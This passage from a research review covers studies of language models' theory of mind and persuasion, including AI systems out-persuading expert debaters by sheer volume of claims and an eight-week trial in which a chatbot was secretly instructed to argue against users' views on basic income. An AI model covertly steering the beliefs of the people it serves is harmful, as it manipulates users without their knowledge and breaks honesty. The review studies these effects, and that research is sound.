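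The explanation fits o3 less well, because o3 did ask questions. In the hidden condition against the program, it asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. In one published game, o3 opened with four facts to show that its proposal would speed up AI development and raise public trust. The target disliked both. o3 asked about the target's preferences only in its fourth message, when the facts it had already revealed counted against it. Its opening would have suited most people, which suggests that o3 started by assuming a typical person and asked about this target's preferences too late.

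Moore and colleagues count knowing when to ask as part of theory of mind, because a persuader with a good model of the target would notice gaps in that model. This seems right, although a persuader could also fail to ask because it plans poorly or picked up a habit of not asking in post-training. Failing to ask matters less when people volunteer what they think. Against human targets with assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition and still won about half the time.

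### Arranging what others see

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to change characters' beliefs without saying anything. A model received a goal, such as making Liam believe Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else, and could move people and objects between rooms. One solution is to let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him out and then move her. This reverses the false belief task, since the model has to produce Maxi's mistake instead of predicting it. Harder tasks involved one character's belief about another's belief, or combined up to three goals.

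The researchers placed 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of them and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. That group was 40 people who had first passed two simple tasks and who moved the characters with a mouse. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 350 times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 209 times.

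GPT-5's results varied more across settings than people's did. The reported variances imply a typical spread of about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on associations between words than people do. But each setting had only 120 tasks, so chance alone could produce a spread of up to nearly 4 points, and the result is weak evidence that models and people use different methods.

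GPT-5's success probably doesn't contradict o3's failure against the program, because GPT-5 is a newer model and its task didn't require it to discover anything. The characters went wherever the model sent them, believed what they saw, and had no desires that the model needed to work out. In this respect the task resembles the MindGames condition in which o3 could see everything and won 65% of the time. Both results suggest that recent models can plan how to change somebody's beliefs when they have the relevant information, but neither shows that a model will look for that information when it doesn't have it.

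Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about a story in which the same goals had already been met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better at answering than at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but in 74 of the false-belief tasks it acted successfully and got at least one question wrong. Question-and-answer tests can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate what a model can do with beliefs.

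### From awareness to behaviour

The best-known evidence of overestimation comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*. They collected 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models had to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once they had learned that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time. An updated version of the paper includes newer models:

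| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The models scored far below 50% on judgement, so they were not guessing. They tended to condemn Mary for buying mouldy chips, although they had said, when asked directly, that she could not have known about the mould. Some of these errors may come from the word "reasonable", which can also mean "wise, given all the facts". The behaviour question does not have that ambiguity, but models still did much worse on it than on the awareness question.

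The gap remained in models as recent as GPT-5, which did worse than the older o1-preview on both behaviour and judgement. Training in reasoning does not reliably help, either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on theory-of-mind tasks, reasoning models generally do no better than similar models without that training, although the two best models in the table are reasoning models. According to *DialToM* (2026), a second recent benchmark, RecToM, found a similar gap in leading models. None of these results covers the strongest systems of late 2026.

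Much of the gap disappears when the prompt includes a reminder of what the character doesn't know. Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42% on judgement. Telling models to think step by step helped much less. One of GPT-4o's step-by-step answers predicted that a neighbour would avoid a toolbox because it contained a venomous snake, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

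*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated the test on three smaller open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on behaviour from 29% to 63%. Worked examples raised it to 66% but lowered the score on judgement from 26% to 14%, so help with one use of a belief did not carry over to another. The size of the gap between recognising mental states and applying them evidently depends a good deal on the test, since it was under 9 points for all three models on a different benchmark, OpenToM.

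The effect of reminders may also explain why GPT-5 did so well at arranging beliefs. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the goal states the belief, so the prompt already draws the model's attention to it. A request for a letter about Mill Street doesn't remind the model of what householders don't know.

### Persuading by volume

A model that is slow to find out what its target thinks can still be more persuasive than people who argue for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world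 champions, raised it by 8.3 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7.

In another experiment, the canvassers raised money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

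The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters mostly because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear difference between people and AI.

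This is strong evidence that volume matters, although limiting length and speed together does not isolate the effect of the claims. The limits also lowered participants' sense of being understood by 6.8 points out of 100. People may therefore feel understood partly because they get long, prompt replies, so the feeling is weak evidence that the system has understood them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, had similar findings. In 91,000 conversations, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion on average. Prompts and post-training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their messages denser with information.

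A persuader can make up for not knowing the individual by making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that more claims may simply make a person more likely to meet the argument they are most receptive to. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being such an argument (the figure is invented). The chance of including at least one would then be 46% in a conversation with 12 claims and 85% in one with 37. A persuader who knew the person well might need only one claim, but a fast writer can make many instead. This strategy fails against the program in MindGames, because stating some of the extra facts loses the game. In an ordinary conversation, an unpersuasive argument usually does no harm beyond taking time to read.

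Paying attention to the individual did not seem to help the human persuaders much. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones they built on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts were going badly, so the comparison doesn't prove that listening is useless.

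All of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on the participants who answered again had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks with the same user

A chatbot that people use every day can learn far more about each of them than a stranger can in a 14-minute conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built such a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. The researchers asked participants who already used another assistant for a document, generated by that assistant, containing their preferences and instructions. After participants had used the new chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject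 came up naturally. Others used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, the covert arguments would produce a swing of about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation a swing of 21.

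The chatbot instructed to persuade covertly raised a basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. This rarity explains only part of the difference between the effects of the covert and open conversations. Among people who received at least one argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned a basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

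Covert persuasion seems to call for a better model of the individual than open persuasion does, since the writer has to anticipate what that person will find natural and what will make them suspicious. The researchers helped the chatbot by having another model remove closing paragraphs that sounded forced. Participants still rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the unaltered chatbot, and they were less willing to recommend it.

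The result is weak evidence about whether the chatbot modelled its users, because both it and the unaltered version had information about them, and the researchers did not test a chatbot without that information. The trial does show that several weeks of acquaintance could not make up for so few words on the subject.

Research on personalised political messages in general suggests that tailoring has a small effect, which Velez and colleagues describe as modest in earlier work. They cite a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which messages about a basic income moved opinion whether the researchers chose them at random or to suit the recipient, while opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the messages were targeted. A persuader may therefore do well enough by modelling a typical reader when most people respond to the same arguments, but poorly when they respond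 to different ones. The trials with AI persuaders don't show how much a model could gain from tailoring when responses differ, because none of them compared arguments written for one person with an equal number written for somebody else.
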